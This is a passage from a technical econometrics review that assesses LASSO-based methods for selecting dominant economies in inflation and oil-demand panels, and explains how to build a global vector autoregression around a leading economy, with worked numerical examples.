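where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds 1/σᵢ, the inverse of each regression's residual standard deviation. The diagonal entry for country i is 1/σᵢ², and the entry in row i and column j is −bᵢⱼ/(σᵢσⱼ). Column j therefore collects country j's links to all the targets. If the aim is to forecast oil demand, the researchers set the rows for other variables to zero, so that the column counts only links to oil demand.

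Ditzen and Ravazzolo instead multiplied each row of I − B by 1/σᵢ². With the true coefficients, their version equals the inverse covariance matrix. The 2026 version equals that matrix only when all residual variances are the same, or if partial correlations replace the regression coefficients in B.

The last two steps, which follow Brownlees and Mesters, are to sort the columns by norm and cut the sorted list where the ratio between neighbouring norms is largest. Ditzen and colleagues use the sum of the absolute values of a column's entries as its norm.

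### A worked example with five countries

Suppose economies B, C, D and E depend on economy A with coefficients 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and there are no other links. All residual variances are 1 except E's, which is 0.2. The entry for A's effect on E is 0.5/√0.2 = 1.12 in absolute value, so A's column norm is 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 1.12 = 3.62.

| Country | Own entry, 1/σᵢ² | Links to others | Column norm | Own entry / norm |
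|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.0 | 2.62 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The ratios between neighbouring norms are 5.0/3.6 = 1.4, then 3.6/1.0 = 3.6, then 1 and 1. The largest comes after the second country, so the rule selects E as well as A. E affects no other country, and its norm is large only because the regression explains it well, which leaves a small residual variance and a large own entry. LASSO and least squares both choose coefficients to make residuals small, so this problem is likely to arise in practice. Under the 2022 scaling, A and E both have norms of 5.0, so the rule still selects both.

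The example assumes that the regression for A finds no links. In a large sample it would find some, because same-period correlation has no direction, so a country that closely follows A also predicts A well. With the coefficients above, the full regression of A on the other four gives E a coefficient of 0.83, larger than A's effect on any of the four. E's column norm becomes 8.2 and A's 7.6, and the rule still selects both. Ditzen and Ravazzolo describe their networks as directed, but an arrow from one country to another means only that the first helps to predict the second in the same quarter.

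### The filters and the threshold

Ditzen and colleagues use the last column of the table as a filter, dropping any country whose own entry accounts for more than 50–60% of its column norm. E has a share of 1.00 and drops out, while A has 0.28 and stays. B, C and D also drop out, which leaves A as the only candidate and no ratio to compute. In the version where A's regression finds links, E's share is only 0.61, so a threshold of 60% removes it but one of 65% would not.

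The threshold sets a minimum for a country's total effect on the others. If the other countries have residual variances of 1 and a country's effects on them sum to S in absolute value, its ratio is 1/(1 + σS), where σ is the country's own residual standard deviation. With σ = 1, the ratio falls below a 50% threshold, and the country passes, if S exceeds 1. For a 60% threshold, S must exceed 0.67. A country that moves 32 others by 0.3 has S = 9.6 and a ratio of 0.09, so it passes at any sensible threshold. The choice of threshold matters when the selection step has found only a few of the links. Countries with small residual variances need larger effects to pass. With σ = 0.5, S must exceed 2 at the 50% threshold.

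When Ditzen and colleagues removed the filter, the selected units changed in both of their country samples. They defend the filter partly on the grounds that its results make economic sense. But a forecaster who adjusts the threshold until the selection looks plausible is again relying on judgement. It is safer to fix the threshold before looking at any forecasts and to report the units selected at several thresholds.

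A second filter, which Kapetanios and colleagues suggested, counts links. Ditzen and Ravazzolo kept only the half of the units with the most links, and Ditzen and colleagues keep only those with more links than the median. This helps distinguish a regional power from a global one. In the 25-country example, both powers have a column norm of 7 in the network matrix, but the regional power has 6 links and the global power has 24. The filter does little in a sparse network. In one of Ditzen and Ravazzolo's inflation networks, only eight of well over a hundred columns had any links, so the median was zero and a single link would have been enough to pass.

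The third filter sets a minimum size. If the two smallest column norms were 0.5 and 0.002, their ratio would be 250, larger than any ratio between the larger norms, and the rule would classify nearly every country as dominant. Ditzen and Ravazzolo avoided this by using the second-largest ratio whenever the largest was the last one. Ditzen and colleagues instead require a minimum share of the total norm, but they define it inconsistently, as 1/N in one place, where N is the number of units, and as one divided by the number of selected units in another. Under the second definition, three selected countries would each need a third of the total, so 1/N, or about 3% for 33 countries, is the more workable reading.

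### How well the procedure works on simulated data

Ditzen and Ravazzolo tested their 2022 version on artificial panels of 50, 100 and 150 series over 50, 100 and 150 periods. In the basic design, five dominant units affect every other unit, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 1. Other designs limit the reach of the dominant units, allow correlation among the other units' shocks, or raise the number of dominant units. The table shows the percentage of the true dominant units that the procedure found in panels of 100 series without common factors. The adaptive LASSO here uses the BIC.

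| Design | Rigorous LASSO: 50 periods | 100 | 150 | Adaptive LASSO: 50 periods | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units that affect all others | 63 | 93 | 100 | 99 | 53 | 100 |
| 5 units that affect only 9 others | 41 | 57 | 56 | 86 | 35 | 96 |
| 5 units, correlated shocks | 11 | 21 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 dominant units | 49 | 77 | 82 | 97 | 42 | 100 |
| 50 dominant units | 34 | 49 | 57 | 43 | 27 | 100 |
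| 90 dominant units | 10 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the basic design, the procedure finds the right units if it has enough periods, and it rarely adds wrong ones. The rigorous LASSO needs about 100 periods. With 50, it finds about three of the five dominant units.

The adaptive LASSO does well when there are more series than periods or fewer, but it often performs badly when the two numbers are equal. With 150 series and 150 periods, the AIC version kept an average of 146 predictors per equation, when the correct number was about five. Ditzen and Ravazzolo suspect that the initial regressions used to set the penalty weights cause the problem, and they report better results with five fewer periods than series. A note to their tables suggests that in some panels they estimated the initial weights from a single regression on all the predictors. With 149 predictors and 150 periods, such a regression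 fits almost perfectly whatever the data, so its coefficients would be mostly noise.

Weak dominance is a harder case. Each dominant unit affects only about as many others as the square root of the panel size, which is nine in a panel of 100. This falls short of the formal definition of dominance, so failing to select such a unit is only partly a mistake. The results in Ditzen and Ravazzolo's tables are more mixed than their statement that both LASSO versions outperform the original Brownlees–Mesters rule in this design. Without common factors, the original rule found at least 95% of the dominant units wherever it could run, well ahead of the rigorous LASSO. With one common factor, it found about half, while the adaptive LASSO found roughly 70% or more unless the numbers of series and periods were equal. With five, the original rule found fewer than one in ten, while the rigorous LASSO found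 60–98%.

In the larger panels, the rigorous LASSO also performs poorly when shocks are correlated across units, which is probably common among neighbouring countries. With 150 series and 50 periods, it selected more than five units on average but found only 3% of the true dominant units. In the same design, the correlation hardly reduced the accuracy of the adaptive LASSO or the original rule. But the adaptive LASSO did worse than the rigorous version in the basic design with five common factors and more series than periods. A real country panel is likely to have both correlated shocks and common factors, so it makes sense to run both versions. If there are clearly more periods than series, the original rule is worth running as well.

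When many units are dominant, the gap that the ratio rule relies on disappears. Every method did badly when 90% of the units were dominant. Such a high share is unlikely in a country panel, but even with 50 dominant units out of 100, the rigorous LASSO identified only 57% of them with 150 periods of data.

These simulations hardly test the problem of country E, an ordinary unit with a very small residual variance. Each ordinary unit's shocks have a variance of at least 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the dominant units in the basic design. The dominant units therefore tend to have the smallest residual variances, which enlarge their column norms and help the rule select them. The results give little indication of how often a small residual variance would mislead the rule in real data. Ditzen and Ravazzolo also assume at least one dominant driver. In a panel without one, their procedure would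 still select the unit with the largest column norm. A forecaster can guard against this by first running the test of Kapetanios and colleagues, which can return no dominant unit.

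## Which economies the tests select

On real data, the tests select different economies for inflation and for oil demand, and the selections also change with the method. The United States appears in most selections, usually beside countries too small to move the world economy. The table lists the economies that Ditzen and Ravazzolo selected for inflation and those that Ditzen and colleagues selected for oil demand. One of the oil samples covers members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For the last column, the researchers added estimated common factors to the regressions.

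| Data | Method | Units selected | With common factors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 33 countries | Rigorous LASSO | US inflation, Belgian inflation | First principal component, or average inflation |
| Inflation, 33 countries | Adaptive LASSO | Chile's short-term interest rate, US inflation | Chile |
| Oil demand, OECD | LASSO | South Korea, United States, Austria | France, South Korea, Japan, Austria, Belgium |
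| Oil demand, OECD | OCMT | Belgium, United States, Austria | France |
| Oil demand, 33 countries | LASSO | Austria, South Korea, France | Belgium joins |
| Oil demand, 33 countries | OCMT | Japan, France | Japan, France |

### Inflation

Ditzen and Ravazzolo used 163 quarters of data, from 1979Q2 to 2019Q4. The original Brownlees–Mesters rule, applied to the 33 inflation rates alone, selected the United States and Belgium. When they added every country's output, equity prices, exchange rate and interest rates as candidates, the rigorous LASSO selected the same two inflation rates. Excluding diagonal entries, American inflation accounts for 30% of the total column norm and Belgian inflation for 27%. The network has only 26 links, of which eight run from the United States to western Europe, Japan and Canada, and five run from Belgium to other European countries. Belgium's share is close to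 the American share because its links are larger on average.

A jump in the oil price raises inflation in many countries in the same quarter, which could make American inflation look more influential than it is. Ditzen and Ravazzolo checked for this by adding the prices of oil, metals and raw materials as candidates. The rigorous LASSO then selected the oil price as a third dominant unit, with 20% of the total norm and links to eight countries, including the United States and Belgium. The United States lost only its link to Switzerland, and its share fell from 30% to 28%, which put it behind Belgium at 29%. Oil therefore seems to explain little of American inflation's apparent influence.

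The adaptive LASSO selected US inflation, with ten links, and Chile's short-term interest rate, with five. Chile's interest rate had the larger share of the total norm, 24% against 20%, and much of that comes from its link with Chile's own inflation. The filter on diagonal entries does not remove this link because the two are separate series, so it counts as influence on another unit. A forecaster looking for units with influence abroad could exclude a country's own variables from its column norms. The adaptive LASSO did not select the oil price even when it was available, so the abstract's claim that oil prices are dominant depends on the rigorous LASSO.

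American inflation is the only unit that all three methods selected. These methods assume that at least one unit is dominant, so the result is better evidence of which country ranks highest than of whether any country is dominant. Ditzen and Ravazzolo also found that the selected units have hardly any effect on inflation in China, India or Norway.

### Oil demand

Ditzen and colleagues selected dominant units from annual growth in oil consumption between 1966 and about 2006. In the OECD sample, LASSO and OCMT both select the United States and Austria but differ on the third country. In the 33-country sample, neither method selects the United States. Even so, Ditzen and colleagues call it a global dominant driver in the abstract, and in the paper's summary they describe it as robust in both samples.

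The United States drops out of the selection in the 33-country panel, although a dominant country should stand out more clearly as the panel grows. This would happen if the United States mattered mainly to rich countries, since the larger panel adds China, India, Brazil and other emerging economies. But the comparison isn't clean, because the larger panel also leaves out some OECD members, such as Poland, Portugal and Greece.

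Ditzen and colleagues conclude that France and Japan are the robust dominant units in both samples, but the selections do not fully support this. In the OECD sample, the tests select France only when the model includes common factors, and Japan only when it includes them and is estimated with LASSO.

Without the filter on diagonal entries, LASSO selects Japan's GDP for the OECD, and OCMT selects Japan's oil consumption. For the 33 countries, OCMT selects South Korea, while LASSO selects oil consumption in Japan and South Korea and the energy intensity (total energy use divided by GDP) of Singapore. Singapore's energy intensity qualified only because of its large link to the country's own oil demand, the same problem as with Chile's interest rate.

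### Leaders and stand-ins

In standardised data, a small country such as Austria or Belgium scores well if its figures track those of many others, whatever the reason.

Suppose every European country's inflation equals a common European component with a variance of 1, plus a shock of its own. Belgium's own shocks have a variance of 0.1 and every other country's have a variance of 0.5. No country affects any other. Belgium's correlation with Italy is then 1/√(1.1 × 1.5) = 0.78, while Germany's correlation with Italy is 1/√(1.5 × 1.5) = 0.67. A LASSO regression for Italy will tend to pick Belgium ahead of Germany, and so will the regressions for France and Spain. Because Belgium's inflation is the least noisy measure of the European component, Belgium gets a large column norm even though it influences no other country.

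The evidence on Belgium fits this account. Ditzen and Ravazzolo defend the selection of Belgium by citing a study by Ciccarelli and Mojon, in which global inflation explained a large share of the variation in Belgian inflation. This is the pattern expected of a country that follows others closely. Ditzen and Ravazzolo also suggest that Belgium is a proxy for the euro area.

In the OECD oil network, Austria's links run to eight European countries and to the United States, although Austrian oil demand is unlikely to drive American demand. Ditzen and colleagues interpret Austria as a proxy for part of a European factor. Belgium, Austria and France also replace one another in the selections as the method or sample changes, as do South Korea and Japan. When several countries in a region are about equally good predictors, the region probably matters more than the particular country.

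A forecaster can test whether an economy is a leader or only a stand-in by adding the average of its neighbours to each regression. In the example, a regression of Italy on Belgium alone gives a coefficient of 1/1.1 = 0.91. Adding the average of ten other European countries cuts Belgium's coefficient to 0.32. If Belgium were a true leader whose inflation the others copied one for one, its coefficient would stay at 1 and the average would get zero. The two cases are hard to distinguish in practice because a leader and the average of its followers move almost together. With followers' shocks of 0.5, the standard error on a true leader's coefficient would be about 0.25 with 163 quarters of data and 0.5 with 41 years of annual data. Quarterly inflation data might be enough to distinguish the two cases, but annual oil data probably would not.

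The American result is ambiguous in the same way. When Ditzen and colleagues added cross-country averages to the OECD regressions, the United States dropped out of both selections. They take this as evidence that it is a global driver whose influence the averages absorb, but a country that merely followed the world cycle closely would drop out too. France remains selected because worldwide averages do not remove a European component, so it may still be a proxy for Europe.

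### What the variance decompositions measure

Ditzen and colleagues also estimated how much each selected country contributes to movements in total oil demand. They fitted a small VAR to annual growth in total demand and in the selected countries' demand from 1966 to 2024, then computed a forecast-error variance decomposition, which divides a forecast's uncertainty among the shocks to each variable. Among the countries LASSO selected for the OECD, South Korea accounts for 14.6% of the uncertainty about total demand ten years ahead, the United States for 1.1% and Austria for 0.9%. The remaining 83.5% comes from shocks to total demand itself.

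These figures depend heavily on the order of the variables. Shocks to American demand and to the OECD total occur in the same year, so a decomposition needs a rule for dividing the movement they share. The Cholesky method that Ditzen and colleagues used assigns all of it to whichever variable comes earlier in the order. For example, if the one-year forecast errors for the total and for the United States have a correlation of 0.8, the United States accounts for 0% of the one-year uncertainty about the total when the total comes first, and 0.8² = 64% when the United States comes first.

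Ditzen and colleagues always put the total first. The selected countries therefore get zero in the first year by construction, and the United States, by far the largest consumer in the group, loses the most. Other orders they tried gave ranges of 1.1–2.8% for the United States and 13.2–15.3% for South Korea. But those orders only rearranged the countries behind the total, so the ranges understate the sensitivity to order.

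The 14.6% is closer to a measure of predictive content. It reflects how much South Korean demand growth, after removing the part explained by the same year's OECD total, helps to account for that total in later years. A South Korean shock raises growth in the OECD total by about one percentage point a year later, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.8 points. Ditzen and colleagues attribute this to South Korea's place in manufacturing and trade, but part of it may instead reflect a long slowdown that South Korea shared with other OECD members. Ditzen and colleagues found similar patterns after removing the selected countries from the total, so the effect does not arise because the total includes South Korean demand.

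In the other samples too, only an Asian country ever has a sizeable share. For the 33 countries, South Korea accounts for 10.1% with the LASSO selection and Japan for 11.6% with the OCMT selection, while France and Austria each stay below 0.4%. The OCMT selection for the OECD contains no Asian country, and its three members, the United States, Austria and Belgium, together account for less than 0.5%. Although they passed every filter for dominance, they add almost nothing to a forecast of the total beyond what its own history provides.

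### Connectedness across 25 economies

*Measuring the Connectedness of the Global Economy* (Greenwood-Nimmo, Nguyen and Shin, 2021) uses a generalised decomposition, which does not depend on the order of the variables. It counts shared movement towards every variable involved, so the shares add up to more than 100% and the paper rescales them. In the example above, the raw shares are 100% for the total and 64% for the United States, which rescale to 61% and 39%. The rescaled shares still do not establish which variable caused the shared movement.

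They applied it to a GVAR with 169 variables for 25 economies, treating eight euro area countries as one. For each variable they computed how much of the four-quarter forecast uncertainty came from each of the other variables, then added up the shares by country. An economy's outward share is the part of the whole system's uncertainty that its shocks cause in other economies. Its net share is the outward share minus the part that other economies' shocks cause in it. The table gives both as percentages, for a sample that ends before the financial crisis and for one that includes the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

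| Source of shocks | Outward, 1980Q2–2007Q2 | Net | Outward, 1980Q2–2008Q4 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.6 | 8.9 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Euro area | 6.1 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Brazil | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Oil price | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Japan | 2.6 | −0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| China | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The United States has only six of the 169 variables, yet its shocks cause more than a tenth of the uncertainty in the whole system. Brazil and China are the only other single countries with positive net shares. Brazil's rank is surprising and may be partly due to its very high inflation until 1994.

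The American share also grows with the horizon, from 6.0% one quarter ahead to 12.8% eight quarters ahead. Some of the influence therefore appears with a delay, which makes it useful for forecasting.

Part of the American lead arises because Greenwood-Nimmo and colleagues left foreign interest rates and equity prices out of the American equations, reasoning that these respond to the United States. Foreign financial shocks therefore have fewer ways to affect the American economy than American shocks have to affect others. The assumption is reasonable for the period, but a ranking from this model is weaker evidence of American dominance than a test that treats every country alike.

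### Whether dominance shifts over time

Extending the sample by six quarters, to the end of 2008, raised the American outward share by more than 60%. A crisis that starts in one country can thus greatly change that country's measured influence, even in a sample that goes back to 1980. The United States may be a less useful predictor in calmer years.

The results also depend on the trade weights. The figures in the table use weights fixed at 1999–2001 values. When Greenwood-Nimmo and colleagues used weights from 2004–2006 or weights that change over time, China's influence rose notably and American influence fell modestly. With changing weights, American influence no longer increased during the crisis, and more of the spillovers came from the euro area and China. A model that fixes its weights at an early date tends to understate the influence of a fast-growing economy.

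Konstantakis and colleagues tested whether one dominant economy is enough, using quarterly data from 1992 to 2014 for the United States, a 17-country euro area, Japan, China, India, Russia, Brazil, Canada and Australia. Two of their eigenvalue ratios, 1.00 and 0.72, exceeded their threshold of 0.40. The third was 0.33 and the rest were smaller. They then compared models by BIC, where lower is better. The United States with the euro area scored −745, the euro area with China −669, the United States with China −636 and the United States alone −610. These figures suggest that China was already a credible second dominant economy, though they compared only six of the 36 possible pairs.

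Other results in the same paper weaken that conclusion. The model with two dominant economies has a lower log-likelihood than the model with one (−1,404 against −1,172) and a root mean squared error nine times as large, yet Konstantakis and colleagues write that it clearly outperforms the one-economy model. The likelihoods are also hard to reconcile with the BIC values, since the paper reports the same number of variables in both models. Its trade ranking is questionable too, because it puts China last of the nine economies, with a score about an eighth of India's, although China exported far more than India throughout the period.

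The oil study, the most recent of these (2026), includes China among its 33 countries, but neither method selects it. The selection years end around 2006, and much of the growth in Chinese oil demand came after 2000, so the result is weak evidence about China's influence now. Since 1970, economies outside the OECD have accounted for 82% of the growth in world oil consumption.

Neither selection procedure allows the dominant units to change over time, as Ditzen and Ravazzolo acknowledge for theirs. A forecaster can repeat the selection on separate periods, but the results will be less reliable. Splitting the inflation sample in half leaves about 81 quarters in each part, fewer than the 100 or so that the rigorous LASSO needs. If a country is selected in only one half, its influence may have changed, or the procedure may have missed it in the other half because the sample was shorter.

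## Building a global vector autoregression around a dominant economy

Chudik and Pesaran trace the global vector autoregression (GVAR) to the Asian financial crisis of 1997, after which large banks needed estimates of what a global shock would cost them. In a GVAR, forecasters estimate the country models one by one and then solve them together. A dominant economy changes both steps because its variables enter every other country's model and its own model has to be of a different kind.

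### The standard country model

Country i's model explains a handful of domestic variables, such as output, inflation, interest rates and the exchange rate. With one lag, it is

xᵢₜ = aᵢ + cᵢt + Φᵢxᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Λᵢ₀x*ᵢₜ + Λᵢ₁x*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Dᵢ₀oₜ + Dᵢ₁oₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the list of domestic variables, x*ᵢₜ the list of star variables and oₜ the price of oil. aᵢ is an intercept, cᵢt is a time trend, and the capital letters stand for tables of coefficients. Each domestic variable has its own equation. Korean output, for example, depends on Korean output, inflation and the Korean interest rate last quarter, and on foreign output, foreign inflation, the foreign interest rate and the price of oil in both this quarter and the last.

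A star variable is a weighted average of the same variable in other countries:

x*ᵢₜ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼₜ

The weights wᵢⱼ are usually the trade shares used earlier to rank countries. Suppose Korea did 40% of its trade with the United States, 35% with China and 25% with Japan, and output in those countries grew by 0.5%, 1.5% and 0.2%. Foreign growth for Korea would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 0.78%.

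Chudik and Smith fixed their weights at average trade flows for 1999–2001. The United States has the largest column sum in these weights, with the euro area very close behind. Trade weights are better suited to output than to interest rates, which also respond to capital flows. Current GVAR software lets a forecaster use trade weights for one variable and financial weights for another.

In theory, the choice of weights stops mattering as the number of countries grows, provided that no country keeps a large weight. But for variables that drift over time, such as the level of output, Chudik and Smith show that the number of countries must also be large relative to the number of quarters. Suppose 26 countries each receive an independent shock with a variance of 1 every quarter, and the shocks never fade. The equally weighted average of one quarter's shocks has a variance of 1/26 = 0.04. After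 98 quarters, the average level has a variance of 98/26 = 3.8, so the national shocks have not cancelled out. Chudik and Smith's panel has these dimensions, so a forecaster should expect the weights to affect the results. For panels of this size, Chudik and Pesaran recommend trade weights, which also reflect cultural and political ties.

### Adding the leader's variables

If one economy is dominant, its variables enter every other country's model in their own right:

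xᵢₜ = (all the terms above) + Bᵢ₀x₀ₜ + Bᵢ₁x₀,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

Here x₀ₜ contains the leader's variables. The star variables stay in the model and still include the leader with its trade weight, so the new coefficients measure how far the leader's influence differs from what that weight implies.

A world of three countries with one variable each illustrates the point. Country 0 is the leader, countries 1 and 2 are followers, and (−1) marks the previous quarter's value:

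x₀ = 0.5x₀(−1)

x₁ = 0.2x₁(−1) + 0.4x₀ + 0.2x₂

x₂ = 0.3x₂(−1) + 0.5x₀ + 0.1x₁

Suppose each follower does half its trade with the leader and half with the other follower. Follower 1's star variable is then x₁* = 0.5x₀ + 0.5x₂, and its equation is the same as

x₁ = 0.2x₁(−1) + 0.4x₁* + 0.2x₀

With the last term, the leader's influence can be estimated as twice that of follower 2. Without it, their coefficients would have to be equal because their trade weights are equal. In follower 2's equation, the corresponding terms are 0.2x₂* + 0.4x₀, so the leader has five times the influence of follower 1.

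Growth in the leader can raise growth in a follower even when the coefficient on the leader's variable is negative. If follower 1's equation contained 0.8x₁* − 0.1x₀, the leader's total same-quarter effect would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3, where 0.5 is the leader's trade weight. The negative coefficient would mean only that the trade weight alone overstated this effect.

Chudik and Pesaran point out that a forecaster can drop the dominant economy's variables from any country's model in which they are insignificant, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate.

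### The leader's own model

The leader can't be modelled like the other countries, since its foreign variables mostly reflect its own influence. The simplest choice is a VAR in the leader's own past:

x₀ₜ = a₀ + Φ₀x₀,ₜ₋₁ + η₀ₜ

The alternative allows feedback from the rest of the world by adding last quarter's global averages, x̃ₜ₋₁:

x₀ₜ = a₀ + Φ₀x₀,ₜ₋₁ + Λ₀x̃ₜ₋₁ + η₀ₜ

In both versions, the leader's equations leave out foreign values from the same quarter, while the followers' equations include the leader's current values. The model therefore attributes any movement the leader and followers share within a quarter to the leader. A shock to the leader affects the followers in the same quarter, but a shock to a follower affects the leader a quarter later at the earliest.

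If that assumption is wrong, it does little harm to forecasts, because they depend on how the variables move together, not on which moved first. It matters much more for estimates of how an American shock affects Europe.

Feedback is easy to justify for the oil price, because world output drives demand for oil. When the dominant unit is a country, a forecaster can test whether the lagged averages are significant. Omitting them adds little error to a forecast one quarter ahead, but the error grows at longer horizons.

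Earlier GVARs gave the United States a special role without treating it as dominant in this sense. In *Exploring the International Linkages of the Euro Area* (2004, later published in a journal), Dees, di Mauro and colleagues let the American model determine the oil price, which every other country took as given. They also excluded from the American model the foreign variables that failed a test of weak exogeneity. The other countries' models contained no separate American variables, so American output could affect Thai output within the quarter only through its weight in Thailand's star variable or through the oil price. Because the oil price was an American variable, a shock to Chinese oil demand would have appeared as a shock in the American model. For some estimates, Dees and colleagues also placed the United States first in the order of countries to identify American shocks. This changes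 the interpretation of a shock but not the forecasts.

Chudik and Smith also derive from theory that a forecaster should estimate the leader's variables and its star variables jointly in one VAR, because they influence each other. For the United States that would mean eight variables, four American and four foreign. They judged the estimates unreliable with their data and moved this version to a supplement. Their main American model takes foreign output and foreign inflation as given, and in it a 1% rise in foreign output raises American output by 0.75% in the same quarter. This is a large response for an economy that is supposed to lead the others, and part of it probably reflects the effect of American output on foreign output.

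### Lags, long-run relations and weak exogeneity

Each extra lag uses up data, so most GVARs use one or two. Chudik and Smith used the AIC to choose between one and two lags of the domestic variables, and fixed the foreign variables at one lag. This gave two domestic lags for 19 of the 26 economies.

Output, inflation and interest rates can drift for decades, but some combinations of them stay stable. If Korean and foreign output both drift but the gap between them keeps returning to a normal level, the two series are cointegrated. A country model includes last quarter's deviation from the normal gap as an error-correction term. Suppose Korean output was 2% above its normal level relative to foreign output last quarter, and the coefficient on the deviation is −0.1. The model then lowers its forecast of Korean growth by 0.2 percentage points.

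A country with four domestic variables can have up to four such relations. Forecasters usually choose the number with Johansen's trace test, which adds relations until the data no longer support another. The test is unreliable in short samples, and Chudik and Pesaran warn that a wrong number can badly damage a GVAR's stability. The number also changed when Chudik and Smith added American variables to the country models, rising from one to three for Australia and falling from two to one for the euro area. A forecaster can avoid the choice by modelling growth rates alone, but then the forecasts ignore any tendency to return to a normal relation.

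Weak exogeneity allows a forecaster to estimate a country's model while taking foreign variables as given. It requires that foreign variables do not adjust when the country deviates from its long-run relations. If Korean output is too high relative to foreign output, for example, the adjustment must come from Korean output. The test regresses the change in a foreign variable on last quarter's deviations from the Korean model's long-run relations and on lagged changes, then uses an F-test to check whether the coefficients on the deviations are all zero.

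Chudik and Smith rejected weak exogeneity at the 5% level in 3 of 102 tests for the model without American variables and in 7 of 177 for the model with them. Chance alone would produce about 5 and 9 rejections, respectively. Three of the seven rejections concern American variables: inflation in Malaysia's model and output in the models for Japan and Chile. American inflation is unlikely to adjust to conditions in Malaysia, so at least that rejection is probably due to chance.

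Few tests fail partly because Chudik and Smith had already removed the foreign interest rate and the foreign exchange rate from the American model, where both had failed under several choices of lags. Such failures are expected for a dominant economy, so a forecaster should look at which tests fail as well as how many.

### Stacking and solving

A follower's equation contains other countries' values for the same quarter, and at the time of the forecast nobody knows them. The forecaster has to solve all the equations together. In the three-country example, suppose last quarter's values were 2 for the leader and 1 for each follower. The leader's forecast is 0.5 × 2 = 1.00. Putting this into the followers' equations gives

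x₁ = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2x₂ = 0.6 + 0.2x₂

x₂ = 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1x₁ = 0.8 + 0.1x₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.98x₁ = 0.76, so x₁ = 0.78 and x₂ = 0.88.

With many countries, matrices do the same work. A link matrix for each country picks out its domestic variables from the full list and builds its star variables from the trade weights. The forecaster can then write every country's model in terms of the same list, xₜ, and stack the models on top of one another:

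G₀xₜ = G₁xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

G₀ holds the same-quarter links between countries, and G₁ holds the effects of last quarter's values. Multiplying by the inverse of G₀ gives the solved model:

xₜ = G₀⁻¹G₁xₜ₋₁ + G₀⁻¹εₜ

This is a VAR of the whole world. In the three-country example, its coefficients are as follows.

| Forecast of | Leader's last value | Follower 1's last value | Follower 2's last value |
|---|---|---|---|
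| Leader | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Follower 2 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

Follower 2's last value helps forecast follower 1, even though it does not appear in follower 1's own equation. To forecast two quarters ahead, the forecaster puts 1.00, 0.78 and 0.88 back into the solved model and gets 0.50, 0.47 and 0.56.

A one-unit shock to the leader raises follower 1 by 0.51 and follower 2 by 0.55 in the same quarter. These effects exceed the direct coefficients of 0.4 and 0.5 because each follower also responds to the other. A one-unit shock to follower 1 raises follower 1 by 1.02 and follower 2 by 0.10 in the same quarter. It does not affect the leader in that quarter or any later one.

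Suppose the leader's equation also included feedback from the followers, equal to 0.1 times their average in the last quarter. The forecasts would rise to 1.10, 0.83 and 0.93. A shock to follower 1 would still not affect the leader in the same quarter, but it would raise the leader by 0.06 a quarter later.

The solved model also lets a forecaster use figures that arrive early. If the leader's figure for the quarter is 1.4 instead of the expected 1.0, the forecasts for the followers rise by 0.4 × 0.51 and 0.4 × 0.55, to 0.98 and 1.10.

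The method fails if G₀ has no inverse. In the example, the solution divides by 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. If each follower's coefficient on the other were 1, the divisor would be zero, and the two equations would not determine the followers' values. Chudik and Pesaran show that G₀ in a standard GVAR can be close to having no inverse when a common factor drives all the countries. Each country's model then explains its variables relative to the world average, and no equation explains the average itself. The remedy is to add an equation that forecasts the average from its own past. In their simulations, the extra equation did not harm the forecasts when G₀ had an inverse and considerably improved them when it had none. A leader's own equation also explains part of the common movement, but the followers' equations must still determine the followers' values.

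### The same world with and without American variables

Chudik and Smith provide the most direct test of this design by comparing two GVARs for 33 countries. Both models explain real output, inflation, the short-term interest rate and the exchange rate from 1979Q2 to 2003Q4, and both include the oil price, for a total of 103 variables. The two GVARs use the same American model, but the larger one adds American output, inflation and the short-term interest rate to the models of the other 25 economies.

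The extra variables forced a sacrifice. With the standard six domestic variables, an equation would have needed 36 coefficients:

- 12 for two lags of the domestic variables
- 12 for current and lagged values of five star variables and the oil price
- 10 for current and lagged values of five American variables
- 2 for the intercept and trend

Chudik and Smith considered estimates of the larger model unreliable with only 98 observations, so they dropped equity prices and long-term interest rates. By the same count, the smaller model has 24 coefficients per equation, or 18 without the American variables. But both dropped variables are financial, and Chudik and Smith expect American dominance to work mainly through financial markets. Their comparison therefore leaves out some of the channels through which the American variables might have mattered most.

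| | Without American variables | With American variables |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run relations | 49 | 52 |
| Average same-quarter coefficient: foreign output | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Average same-quarter coefficient: foreign inflation | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Average same-quarter coefficient: foreign short-term rate | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Average same-quarter coefficient: American output | – | −0.16 |
| Average same-quarter coefficient: American inflation | – | 0.27 |
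| Average same-quarter coefficient: American short-term rate | – | −0.25 |
| Fall in the euro area's short-term rate within a year, after a 0.20-point fall in the American rate | 0.02 points | 0.12 points |

The American variables had significant same-quarter effects in 18 of 74 cases, including some in the euro area, Japan and the United Kingdom. None were in Canada, which is surprising given its close ties to the United States. Canada's star variables are already mostly American, so either its trade weights are about right or the data cannot separate the effects of the American variables from those of the star variables.

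Chudik and Smith interpret the averages as evidence that the trade weights overstate American influence on output within the quarter and understate it on inflation. These averages are sensitive to a few extreme estimates. The coefficient on the American interest rate is −12.35 for Brazil, which had very high inflation in these years. Excluding Brazil changes the average from −0.25 to 0.28, and excluding Argentina as well changes it to 0.05.

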